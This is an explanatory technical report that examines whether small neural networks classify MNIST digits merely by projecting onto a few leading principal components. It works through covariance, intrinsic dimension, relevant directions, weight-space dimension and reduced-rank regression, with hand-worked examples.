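# Do tiny neural networks reach high accuracy by exploiting low-dimensional structure?

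## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, each of which multiplies numbers by adjustable weights and adds the results. Training changes those weights step by step until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Some very small networks do well at tasks that look hard, such as telling handwritten digits apart. One simple explanation is that images of digits vary mainly in a few ways, and that a network needs little more than those few to tell the digits apart. This explanation combines several claims, each of which could be true or false separately.

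A network that classifies 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of single digits might have 784 inputs, one per pixel, a hidden layer of 16 units, and 10 outputs, one per digit. Such a network is usually written as 784–16–10. *HalfNet* (2026), a paper on networks with partly random weights, uses the same notation for a 784–64–10 network.

Each hidden unit multiplies each pixel value by its own weight for that pixel, adds the products and a number called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. In the notation of the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), slightly simplified, the unit computes a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b and outputs f(a). A common choice for f is the ReLU, which returns a if a is positive and zero otherwise. For example, with three pixel values of 0, 0.5 and 1, weights of 2, −1 and 1.5, and a bias of −0.25, the total is 0.75 and the unit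 outputs 0.75. With a bias of −2, the total would be −1 and the unit would output zero.

The ten output units form weighted sums of the 16 hidden values in the same way. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each sum and divides each result by the total of all ten. This gives ten positive numbers that add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities. The network's answer is the digit with the largest probability.

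The network's parameters are its weights and biases. The hidden layer has 784 × 16 = 12,544 weights and 16 biases, and the output layer has 16 × 10 = 160 weights and 10 biases, for a total of 12,730 parameters. More than 98% of them belong to the hidden layer.

The images come from MNIST, a dataset that LeCun et al. (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, assembled from two older collections of the US standards agency NIST. Census Bureau employees wrote the digits in one collection, and high-school students wrote those in the other. NIST had meant the employees' digits, which were much cleaner, for training and the students' for testing, so any result would have depended on that choice. LeCun et al. mixed the two collections, scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in a field of 28 by 28. MNIST has 60,000 training images, which are used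 to set the weights, and 10,000 test images, which are not used in training. The students' digits in the training set came from 250 writers, and those in the test set came from 250 others.

Accuracy is the share of test images for which the network gives the right digit. (Many papers report the error rate, which is 100% minus the accuracy.) With ten digits in roughly equal numbers, the chance level, or the accuracy of blind guessing, is about 10%. Chance is easy to beat, so a more useful comparison is a baseline, the score of a simpler method on the same test images. LeCun et al. included a linear classifier as a baseline. It has 7,850 parameters and no hidden layer; it computes ten weighted sums of the pixels and picks the digit with the largest sum. Only accuracy above such a baseline is evidence that the hidden layer helps.

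### Covariance, principal components and projection

An MNIST image is a list of 784 numbers, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space. The training set is a cloud of 60,000 such points, and the deflationary explanation is about the shape of that cloud.

The variance of a pixel measures how widely its values spread around their mean. The covariance of two pixels measures whether they vary together. It is positive if both tend to be above their means in the same images, negative if one tends to be high where the other is low, and zero if they have no linear relation. The covariance matrix holds the covariance of every pair of pixels, with the variances on its diagonal. Neighbouring pixels in images are strongly correlated, as LeCun et al. point out, so the cloud of data points is longer in some directions than in others.

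We can work this through by hand with two pixels. Suppose five images have the values (7, 7), (1, 1), (5, 3), (3, 5) and (4, 4). Both pixels have a mean of 4, and subtracting it leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0). To get the variance of the first pixel, we add the squares of these new values for that pixel and divide by one less than the number of images, which gives (9 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 5. The second pixel also has variance 5. For the covariance, we add the products of each image's two new values instead of the squares, which gives (9 + 9 − 1 − 1 + 0) / 4 = 4. The covariance matrix S therefore has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5).

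*Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) shows how to find the direction along which a cloud of points spreads most. The variance along a direction a, written as a vector of length 1, is aᵀSa. Maximising this while holding the length at 1 leads to the equation Sa = λa. Its solutions are the eigenvectors of S, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The stretching factor λ, called the eigenvalue, equals the variance along that direction. In the example, the equation requires (5 − λ)² − 16 = 0, so λ is 9 or 1. The cloud spreads most along the diagonal direction (1, 1), which has eigenvalue 9 and along which both pixels brighten together. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to (1, −1), along which one pixel brightens as the other darkens.

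These eigenvectors are the principal components of the data. They are ranked by variance, and the highest-ranked are called the leading components. Jolliffe and Cadima reserve the name "principal components" for the new variables obtained by measuring the data along the eigenvectors, and find it confusing to call the eigenvectors themselves by that name. Sihag, Cavallo and colleagues (2026) use the name for the eigenvectors in *Learning with Covariance Matrices*. From here on, "principal component" means the eigenvector, a direction in the space of inputs.

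The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, here 9 + 1 = 10, the same as the sum of the two pixel variances, 5 + 5. The first component accounts for 9 of the 10, so its variance explained is 90%. The variance explained by a set of components is the sum of their shares. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a common cut-off for how much is enough, and call it subjective. On MNIST, the ten leading components account for 48.8% of the pixel variance in the training set, according to *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026). If the variance were spread equally over all 784 directions, ten of them would account for about 1.3%.

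A projection is a linear map that keeps the part of an input lying along chosen directions and discards the rest. Projecting the five images onto either component turns each into a single number:

| Image | After subtracting the mean | Along the first component | Along the second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (−3, −3) | −4.24 | 0 |
| (5, 3) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.41 |
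| (3, 5) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1.41 |
| (4, 4) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

After projection onto the first component, the last three images are identical, so no later computation can distinguish them. A projection doesn't have to use principal components; for example, keeping the first pixel and dropping the second is also a projection.

### Few parameters and few units

A network can be small in its number of parameters or in its width, the number of units in a hidden layer. In this report, "tiny" means roughly ten to a few thousand parameters. The networks in *AlgZoo*, a collection that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published as test cases for people who try to explain networks, have between 8 and 1,408. A narrow network can still have many parameters. The 784–16–10 network has 12,730, somewhat above the tiny range, because each of its 16 hidden units needs 784 weights. With four hidden units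 it would have 3,190, fewer than half as many as the linear classifier, which has no hidden layer.

Convolutional networks show the opposite combination, with few parameters for the amount of computation they do. Each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and many units apply the same set of weights to different patches. The first hidden layer of LeNet-5, the best-known network in LeCun et al., contains six sheets of 28 by 28 units, 4,704 in total. Each unit takes input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and all the units in a sheet use the same 25 weights and the same bias. So the layer has 6 × 26 = 156 parameters, although it has 122,304 connections. If each unit had its own weight for every pixel of LeNet-5's 32 by 32 input, the layer would need about 4.8 million parameters. LeNet-1, an earlier and smaller network of the same kind, has about 2,600 parameters in total, which makes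 it tiny by that count, but it still needs about 100,000 multiplications and additions to process one image.

The deflationary explanation depends on width more than on the parameter count. Blum and Kannan observed in 1994 that the output of a network with k units in its first hidden layer depends on the input only through k weighted sums. For the 784–16–10 network, these sums are 16 numbers per image. LeNet-5's first layer outputs 4,704 numbers, and a low parameter count does not reduce that total.

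### What counts as a mechanism

A network's mechanism is the sequence of internal computations that turns an input into an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find these mechanisms. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the field's aim as completely reverse engineering a model's computations, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes it as understanding the computational mechanisms that underlie a network's capabilities.

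Accuracy measures only whether outputs are correct, so different mechanisms can have the same accuracy. Suppose that in the two-pixel example the task is to pick out the image (7, 7). One rule outputs yes if the sum of the pixels exceeds 9. Another outputs yes if the first pixel exceeds 6, regardless of the second. Both rules are right on all five images, but they disagree on (8, 0), which is not one of the five.

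3Blue1Brown's online lesson *Analyzing our neural network* describes how people hoped a network with two hidden layers of 16 units would recognize digits. The first layer would detect small edges, the second would combine them into loops and strokes, and the outputs would assemble these into a digit. A much cruder mechanism would measure each image along a few fixed directions and apply a simple rule to the results. We can look for traces of either mechanism in the weights, because each first-layer unit's 784 weights form a picture of the pixel pattern it responds to.

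### The explanation as an argument

Set out in full, the deflationary explanation has three premises.

1. A few directions in the space of inputs carry most of the information about the label.
2. Those directions are the leading principal components.
3. Trained tiny networks use them.

The conclusion is that high accuracy is not evidence of a richer mechanism, meaning anything more than projecting the data onto its leading components and applying a simple rule. "Low-dimensional structure" can also mean other things, such as data lying on a curved surface, but this form of the argument needs only straight directions and the variance along each.

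The first premise can be stated exactly in terms of z, the k numbers we get by projecting an image onto k directions. For any z, each digit has some probability of being the right label, and the best possible classifier that uses only z picks the most probable digit. *Second scaling regime in high-dimensional function approximation and curse of dimensionality* (2026) sets up its MNIST problem this way, with z taken from leading components. The premise is true for a given k if some choice of k directions lets that classifier come close to the accuracy available from all 784 pixels. How close it must come, and how small k must be, are matters of degree.

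The second premise is the easiest to take for granted, partly because of how people describe principal component analysis. Jolliffe and Cadima write that the method aims to preserve as much variability as possible, and they equate variability with "statistical information". Sihag and colleagues write of projecting data to preserve the "most signal" for a learning task. Yet the covariance matrix is calculated without labels, and Sihag and colleagues list the method's separation from the task as one of its weaknesses. In the two-pixel example, suppose the label records which pixel is brighter. The images (5, 3) and (3, 5) then have different labels, but the first component, with 90% of the variance, is 0 for both. The second component, with the other 10%, separates them. A single direction carries everything about this label, as the first premise requires, but that direction has the lower variance,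 so the second premise fails. For MNIST, *Second scaling regime in high-dimensional function approximation and curse of dimensionality* raises the possibility that low-variance components still carry useful information about the digit.

The first two premises concern only the data and the labels, so testing them doesn't require training a neural network. The third concerns the trained network's weights. Testing it requires examining the network, because a network might rely on other directions even if the leading components are sufficient for the task.

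The conclusion does not depend equally on all three premises. If a projection onto leading components and a simple rule already reach a certain accuracy, then that accuracy is compatible with both a poor mechanism and a rich one, regardless of how any particular network works. LeCun et al. built a classifier of this kind in 1998. It projects each image onto 40 principal components, forms all products of pairs of the 40 numbers, and takes weighted sums. The third premise supports the stronger claim that the trained network uses the poor mechanism. Even the weaker claim applies only up to the accuracy that the simple method reaches. If a network scores several points higher, the projection does not yet account for the difference.

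## Four meanings of low-dimensional structure

Many accounts of why neural networks succeed appeal to the "low-dimensional structure" of real data. The phrase covers four different properties:

- concentrated variance: a few straight directions hold most of the data's variance;
- low intrinsic dimension: the data lie on or near a surface, possibly a curved one, where a few coordinates are enough to locate a point;
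- few relevant directions: the label depends on the input only through its projection onto a few directions, whatever the variance along them;
- few free numbers in weight space: training can solve the task by adjusting far fewer numbers than the network has weights.

A task can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, evidence for low intrinsic dimension does not necessarily support a claim about principal components.

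### Concentrated variance

The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, sorted from largest to smallest, form the spectrum of the data. We measure how concentrated the variance is by counting how many of the largest eigenvalues are needed to reach a chosen share of the total. On MNIST, where ten components hold about half of the variance, the top 50 hold over 80%, according to *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* (2026). *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) reports that about 100 components keep 90%, and the code notebook *Chapter 8* reports that 154 are needed for 95%. Comparing these counts with the full 784 pixels slightly overstates the concentration, because 65 of the pixels are zero in every image, according to *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019). At most 719 components have any variance, and 154 is about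 a fifth of them.

Whether a spectrum looks low-dimensional depends a good deal on the variance threshold. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) analyzes a set of galaxy images with 4,096 pixels each. In these images, 23 components account for 80% of the variance, but reaching 90% requires 129 components and reaching 95% requires 356.

In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects, the first components explain an even larger share of the variance. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) reports that the first component, which separates dark images from bright ones, explains about 24% of the variance, and that the top five together explain about 40%. Overall brightness presumably reveals little about which object a photograph shows, so a large share of the variance may be of little use for predicting the label.

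### Low intrinsic dimension

A curve can have intrinsic dimension 1 and still spread its variance evenly over as many directions as we like. For example, an angle θ drawn uniformly from the full circle gives the 2M coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, and so on up to cos Mθ, sin Mθ. As θ goes around the circle, the point with these coordinates traces a closed curve in 2M-dimensional space, and θ alone determines where the point is. Each coordinate has mean zero and variance ½, and the product of any two different coordinates averages to zero. The covariance matrix is therefore ½ times the identity, so all 2M eigenvalues are equal. With M = 50, each of the 100 principal components holds 1% of the variance, so it takes 90 components to reach 90%.

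The reverse can also happen. A needle-shaped cloud of points in 100 dimensions can have 99% of its variance along one direction and the remaining 1% spread over the other 99, but locating a point exactly still takes 100 numbers.

Because a spectrum cannot detect curved surfaces, researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. On a curve, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a sheet it quadruples the number, and on an m-dimensional surface it multiplies it by 2 to the power m. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used an estimator that Levina and Bickel built on this fact in 2005. If T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ are the distances from an image to its k nearest neighbours, then

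1/m = the average of ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) over j = 1, …, k − 1.

If the three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 1.5 and 2, the two logarithms are 0.69 and 0.29, their average is 0.49, and m is about 2. If the distances are 1.8, 1.9 and 2, the average is 0.078 and m is about 13. In high dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours are all almost equally far away. Pope and colleagues averaged 1/m over all the images and took the reciprocal. They also tried three other methods on some of the datasets, including CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

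| Dataset | Numbers per image | Estimate with k = 3 | Estimate with k = 20 | Range of the three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 13 | 7–25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 26 | 7–96 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 43 | – |

All of these numbers are far below the number of pixels, but they are not precise. Pope and colleagues checked their estimator on artificial images from a generator, a network that turns 128 input numbers into a picture. If all but ten of the inputs are fixed, the pictures lie on a surface of at most ten dimensions, and the estimates for pictures of one dog breed were near ten. With 64 free inputs, the estimates ranged from 20 to 32 depending on k, and with 128 they were almost the same. This alone doesn't prove an error, because the number of free inputs is only an upper bound on the dimension. The error is clearer in another test, where they added random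 noise to CIFAR-10 so that the data had at least 256 dimensions, but the estimates were between 20 and 28. They attribute such shortfalls to having too few images.

Later estimates for MNIST vary widely. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) lists estimates of 9 and of at most 10, and describes an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it) that reconstructs the digits accurately from five numbers. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports an estimate of 97 from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. That estimate fell to about 30 when the images were shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels. The results probably differ partly because some methods count more fine detail than others, since an autoencoder can rebuild a legible digit without reproducing every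 small variation in the stroke.

There is better evidence that intrinsic dimension affects learning. Pope and colleagues generated pictures of two dog breeds with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs and trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with millions of weights, to tell the breeds apart. With more free inputs, the network needed more training images to reach a given test error. Changing the number of pixels made little difference. But ResNet-18 is thousands of times larger than a tiny network, and its many layers help it follow a curved surface. We can't infer from this result whether a network with one narrow layer could benefit in the same way.

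### Few relevant directions

Theorists often put the low-dimensional structure in the label and give the inputs none, as Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026) observe in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*. In the simplest case, the inputs are d independent Gaussians, each with variance 1, and the label is sign(w·x), which is +1 if the weighted sum w·x is positive and −1 if negative. The label depends on only one direction, w. The inputs are isotropic, meaning they have the same variance in every direction, so no principal component explains more variance than any other.

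Principal component analysis is little help here. In a finite sample, only chance fluctuations make some directions rank above others, so keeping the top k amounts to keeping k random directions. The projection of w onto these directions has length ρ ≈ √(k/d), and the best guess from the projected data is right with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. With d = 100 and k = 10, this is about 60%, whereas projecting the data onto w alone gives 100%.

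Finding the relevant directions requires the labels, which principal component analysis doesn't use. For sign(w·x), we can average the inputs with label +1, average those with label −1, and subtract. The difference points along w, because both averages are zero in every perpendicular direction. But if the label depends on whether |w·x| is large, both averages are also zero along w, and the method fails.

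A more general method first fits a smooth function f that predicts the label. The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the prediction changes fastest at the input x. We compute it at many inputs and average the matrices ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ. If f depends on the input only through k directions, every gradient lies in the span of those directions. The averaged matrix then has at most k non-zero eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors span the directions that f depends on. The result applies to the label only to the extent that f fits it well.

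For MNIST, the linear classifier with 7,850 parameters compares ten weighted sums of the pixels, each with a constant added. The winner depends only on the nine differences between one sum and each of the others, and each difference is also a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. At most nine directions are therefore needed to match the linear classifier's accuracy, though they need not be the leading components.

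The parity label is the product of d independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. It depends on every input, since flipping any one flips the label. Knowing all but one of the inputs gives no better than a 50% chance of guessing the label. The inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so again no principal component explains more variance than any other.

A single direction is still enough to compute parity. With three inputs, sums of 3, 1, −1 and −3 correspond to products of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The sum is a projection onto the direction (1, 1, 1), and it determines the label. However, with d inputs, the rule that turns the sum into a label has to switch back and forth d times as the sum goes from d down to −d.

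Similar tricks work for any data with a limited set of possible values. MNIST pixels have 256 brightness levels, so if we give the pixels the weights 1, 256, 256² and so on, the weighted sum is different for every possible image. The best possible classifier that uses only this one number loses nothing, although its rule would be absurdly complicated. So it means little to count relevant directions in such data unless we also limit how complicated the rule may be. (With Gaussian inputs and the product of their signs as the label, no such trick exists, and all d directions are needed for perfect accuracy.)

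Relevant directions and leading components can also coincide. Cornacchia and Massoulié argue that much of the structure in images, text and genetic data is in the inputs themselves. They study a model where groups of inputs are noisy copies of a few hidden signs. Suppose 300 inputs form three groups of 100, and each input matches its group's hidden sign 90% of the time. Two inputs in the same group then have covariance 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For each group, the direction that weights its inputs equally has variance 1 + 99 × 0.64 = 64.36, while the remaining directions each have variance 0.36. The three leading components hold 64% of the total variance and determine the hidden signs almost perfectly, so they can be used to predict any label that depends only on those signs, even their product.

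Cornacchia and Massoulié proved that in this model, a one-hidden-layer network trained one layer at a time can learn any such label. If the signal is strong enough, the number of examples it needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. In earlier results for isotropic inputs, it grows as a power of the number of inputs.

### Few free numbers in weight space

The remaining property concerns the network's weights. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduces it with a toy problem that has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The weights in the first group must add up to 1, those in the second to 2, and so on up to 10. This imposes ten conditions, so from any solution we can move in 990 independent directions without breaking a condition. Li and colleagues call the number of remaining dimensions, ten, the intrinsic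 dimension of the problem. It is a different quantity from the intrinsic dimension of the data, despite the shared name.

A real network has no such list of conditions, so Li and colleagues estimated the number by experiment. They drew random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P with d columns, and kept both fixed. They set the network's weights to θ₀ + Pv and trained only the d numbers in v, which confined the weights to a random d-dimensional slice of the full space. In the toy problem, a ten-dimensional slice generally meets the 990-dimensional set of solutions at one point, much as a line generally meets a plane at one point in three-dimensional space. For real tasks, they raised d until the network reached 90% of a baseline performance, usually that of the best conventionally trained network.

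| Task | Network | Parameters | Free numbers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | LeNet | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| MNIST, shuffled labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |
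| ImageNet | SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

The shuffled versions of MNIST separate this property from the others. For shuffled pixels, Li and colleagues chose one random reordering of the pixels and applied it to every image. This leaves every distance between images, every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix and the number of relevant directions exactly as they were. The fully connected network still needed 750 free numbers, but LeNet, whose units look at small patches of neighbouring pixels, needed 1,400 instead of 290. For shuffled labels, the images stayed the same and each training image received a random digit as its label. The requirement rose to 190,000, in a network that had needed 750 with the correct labels. (Since random labels give a network nothing to generalise, the 90% threshold here refers to accuracy on the training images.)

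The 90% threshold is lenient. A network can pass it on MNIST while misclassifying a tenth of the images, and the CIFAR-10 numbers that Li and colleagues report are for just over 50% accuracy. When they required the baseline's full performance instead, the measured dimension varied widely and could come close to the total number of weights.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) also questions whether the method measures what its name suggests, because the result depends on the chosen tolerance and on the training procedure, including settings such as the learning rate. Training may miss a solution even when the random slice contains one. In the paper's experiments, networks trained further after their smallest weights were removed often did well with fewer parameters than random slices needed. So 750 is the number of parameters that one procedure needed, and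 other procedures might need fewer.

This also doesn't mean that a network with 750 parameters would do as well. Li and colleagues trained 1,000 small fully connected networks in the ordinary way, and at most accuracy levels, the smallest network to reach that level had more parameters than the random-slice method had free numbers. Restricting training to 750 free numbers also doesn't limit the network to a few input directions. The network behind that figure has two hidden layers of 200 units, and its first layer still computes 200 different weighted sums of the pixels.

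Low-dimensional structure can also appear in how networks' predictions change during training, which is easy to confuse with the other meanings. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, saved about 150,000 snapshots of networks during training on CIFAR-10 and compared their predicted probabilities for the training images. Three dimensions captured 76% of the differences between snapshots, on a measure similar to variance explained. A network could show this pattern and still use many input directions.

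### Which property each premise needs

The first premise of the deflationary explanation is that a few directions carry most of the information about the label. The parity example shows that the premise must also limit the rule that predicts the label from those directions. If the classifier can be any function of the projected data, one direction is always enough for digital images, so the premise is trivially true. From here on, the premise means that a simple rule applied to a few directions comes close to the best accuracy possible with all the pixels.

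The second premise, that those directions are the leading principal components, holds only if variance is concentrated in a few components and the relevant directions lie mostly within the space those components span. The test is to project the images onto the leading components and measure how accurately a simple rule can classify them.

The third premise, that trained tiny networks use the leading components, is also about relevant directions, but these are relevant to the network's output instead of the correct label. The gradient method suits this premise well because a trained network is a known function, so we don't have to fit one first.

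None of the three premises depends on low intrinsic dimension. The estimates of 7 to 13 for MNIST's intrinsic dimension might help explain why digits are easy to learn, but they are not evidence that 7 to 13 principal components are enough to recognise them.

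## Why a narrow network must project its input, and onto which directions

As Blum and Kannan observed, a fully connected network with k first-layer units depends on its input only through k weighted sums. For an image x with d pixels, these sums are Wx, where W is the matrix of weights, with k rows and d columns. The rest of the network (biases, activation functions, later layers, the softmax) is a function g of those k numbers, so the network computes g(Wx).

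If Wv = 0, adding v to an image x doesn't change the output, no matter how large v is, because W(x + v) = Wx + Wv = Wx and g receives the same k numbers. These vectors form the null space of W, which has at least d − k dimensions, or at least 768 of the 784 for the 784–16–10 network. Every image is the sum of a part in the space that the rows of W span and a part in the null space, and only the first part affects the output. That part is a projection of the image onto at most 16 directions. The output may depend on fewer than 16, because two units can have proportional weights and later layers can multiply a unit's output by zero.

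A narrow network therefore uses a low-dimensional projection by construction, even before training, when its weights are random, or after training on shuffled labels. The projection is present at both 10% and 95% accuracy, so its presence can't explain the difference between them.

The architecture does not determine which projection the network uses. Specifying a 16-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space takes 16 × 768 = 12,288 numbers. The hidden layer has 12,544 weights, so nearly all of its degrees of freedom specify the subspace, and the other 256 only set the units' weight vectors within it. The span of the 16 leading components is one possible choice.

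The narrow layer must also come first for the network to project its input. In a 784–1000–16–10 network, the first layer computes 1,000 weighted sums, which are generally enough to recover every pixel. The later layers depend on only 16 numbers, but these are nonlinear functions of the whole image, not a projection of the pixels, so the images that share the same 16 values generally form a curved surface instead of a flat one.

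### Few parameters without a bottleneck

A convolutional network can have very few parameters and still depend on hundreds of directions. A single 5 × 5 patch of weights fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions on a 28 × 28 image, so 25 weights and one bias produce 576 sums. The matrix for this layer has 576 rows, each containing the same 25 weights in different places.

These rows are linearly independent. The patch's first non-zero weight, reading left to right and top to bottom, falls on a different pixel in each row, and every pixel before it has weight zero. In any combination of rows, take the row whose first non-zero weight comes earliest. No other row can cancel that weight, so the combination can't be zero. The layer therefore preserves 576 directions.

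The network then applies a ReLU to each of the 576 sums, averages the results, and computes each of the ten outputs from that average with one weight and one bias. The whole network has 46 parameters. If the pixels can take any value, then for each unit there is an input that activates only that unit, and near that input the output changes along the unit's weights, so the output depends on all 576 directions. Without the ReLU, the average would be a single weighted sum of the pixels, and the output would depend on only one direction.

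This network would probably recognise digits poorly, but it shows that a network with few parameters can depend on many directions. The 784–16–10 network has 277 times as many parameters but depends on at most 16 directions. A trained convolutional network might still rely on few directions, but we would have to measure this to know.

### The best directions for rebuilding the input

The best k directions depend on the task. They can be found exactly for linear networks, which have no activation functions. A linear network with one hidden layer computes AWx, where A holds the output weights, so it is equivalent to the single matrix AW. The hidden layer's only effect is to limit the rank of that matrix to k, so all the outputs lie in a k-dimensional subspace. *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) notes that this limit makes the training problem less simple than it looks. Matrices of rank k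 or less do not form a convex set, since the average of two matrices of rank 1 can have rank 2.

We start with an autoencoder whose input data has had its mean subtracted. The network is trained to reproduce its input x, and its error is the average squared distance between x and its output AWx. For a given output subspace, the best output for each x is the closest point in that subspace, which is the orthogonal projection of x onto it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of x equals the squared length of the projection plus the squared error. Averaging over the data shows that the total variance equals the variance kept plus the average squared error, so the best subspace keeps the most variance.

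To find it, let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and v₁, v₂, … the principal components. The variance that a subspace keeps is

c₁λ₁ + c₂λ₂ + …,

where cⱼ is the squared length of vⱼ after projection onto the subspace. Each cⱼ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to k. The sum is largest when the k largest eigenvalues each get a coefficient of 1 and the rest get 0. The best subspace is therefore the span of the k leading components, and the remaining error is the sum of the other eigenvalues. For the five two-pixel images, with eigenvalues 9 and 1, an autoencoder with one hidden unit can reduce the error to 1 and no further.

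Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, connected autoencoders with principal components. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, described the error surface of linear networks. Apart from the best solution, every point where the gradient is zero is a saddle point, where some change to the weights still lowers the error. The linear autoencoder therefore has no inferior local minimum where training could get stuck.

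The best solution determines the subspace but not the weights of individual units. For any invertible k-by-k matrix C, replacing W with CW and A with AC⁻¹ leaves AW unchanged. Kunin and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proved that a penalty on the squared weights removes enough of this freedom to make the individual components recoverable from the output weights. Baldi and Hornik expected C to look rather random without such a penalty, and they thought this was why earlier simulations had not revealed the link to principal components. A network could use exactly the leading subspace without any unit's weights resembling a principal component. We therefore have to compare whole subspaces to test the deflationary explanation's third premise, that trained tiny networks use the leading components.

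Bourlard and Kamp also concluded that nonlinear hidden units don't help an autoencoder whose output layer is linear. The outputs are linear combinations of the k hidden values, no matter how those values are computed, so they lie in a k-dimensional subspace and the same lower bound applies. A network with smooth activation functions can get arbitrarily close to the bound by keeping the weighted sums into its hidden units small, because a smooth function is nearly linear over a short range.

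More than thirty years later, *Autoencoders reloaded* (Bourlard and Kabil, 2022) checked this on larger datasets. On MNIST with 50 hidden units, linear and sigmoid autoencoders had reconstruction errors between 9.01 and 9.11, compared with 9.14 for principal component analysis. On a set of speech recordings, sigmoid autoencoders with 250 hidden units still had an error of 0.05 after training, over 30 times the bound of 0.0015 given by principal component analysis. Yet a classifier that used their hidden values to identify speech sounds was right 55% of the time, compared with 57% for one that used the principal components.

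*Nonlinear Autoassociation Is Not Equivalent to PCA* (2000) argues that nonlinear autoencoders behave differently from linear methods and can outperform them at classification. This doesn't contradict the bound, which limits only the squared error on the training data. A network can still behave quite differently from PCA if its training stops short of the minimum or if it receives inputs unlike its training data.

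### The best directions for predicting a label

For digit classification, the target y can be a list of ten numbers, with 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. Subtract the means again, and write Σxx for the covariance matrix of the inputs, Σxy for the matrix of covariances between inputs and targets, and Σyx for its transpose. With no limit on rank, the linear prediction with the smallest average squared error is the ordinary least-squares one,

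ŷ = Σyx Σxx⁻¹ x.

The residual y − ŷ is uncorrelated with every input. The squared error of any other linear prediction is therefore the error of ŷ plus the average squared distance between that prediction and ŷ. The weights affect only the second term, so minimizing the error of a network with k hidden units means bringing its outputs as close to ŷ as possible while they stay in a k-dimensional subspace.

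This is the autoencoder problem again, with ŷ in place of x, and the solution is to project ŷ onto the k leading eigenvectors of its own covariance matrix. That matrix is

Σyx Σxx⁻¹ Σxy.

Its eigenvectors u₁, …, uₖ are directions in output space. The hidden units measure the input along the corresponding directions in input space, Σxx⁻¹Σxy u₁, …, Σxx⁻¹Σxy uₖ.

Statisticians call this method reduced-rank regression. Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven (2026), in *On Reduced Rank Regression*, attribute the formula to Izenman (1975). *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, includes a proof. Baldi and Hornik derived the formula for linear networks, with the autoencoder (y = x) as a special case. In that case, the product of the three matrices simplifies to Σxx, and the solution projects x onto its leading principal components.

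For any other target, Σxx⁻¹ makes a large difference. Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven prove that the formula is equivalent to one that begins by whitening the inputs, which means rescaling the data so that every direction has equal variance. Only then does the method pick the directions that covary most with the targets. A direction gets no credit for having high variance. If we multiply one input by ten, the best solution divides its weight by ten and makes the same predictions as before, whereas the leading components can change completely. (This is true of the optimum. A network that stops training early may still favour high-variance directions.)

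With a single target and a single hidden unit, we can write the best direction in terms of the principal components. If the data's coordinate along vⱼ has covariance bⱼ with the target, the direction is

(b₁/λ₁)v₁ + (b₂/λ₂)v₂ + ….

With one target, the best direction lies within the span of the k leading components only if the target is uncorrelated with all later components. It coincides with the first component only if the target is correlated with that component alone. With several targets, the best k directions span the same space as the k leading components if no target is correlated with later components and predicting the targets requires all k.

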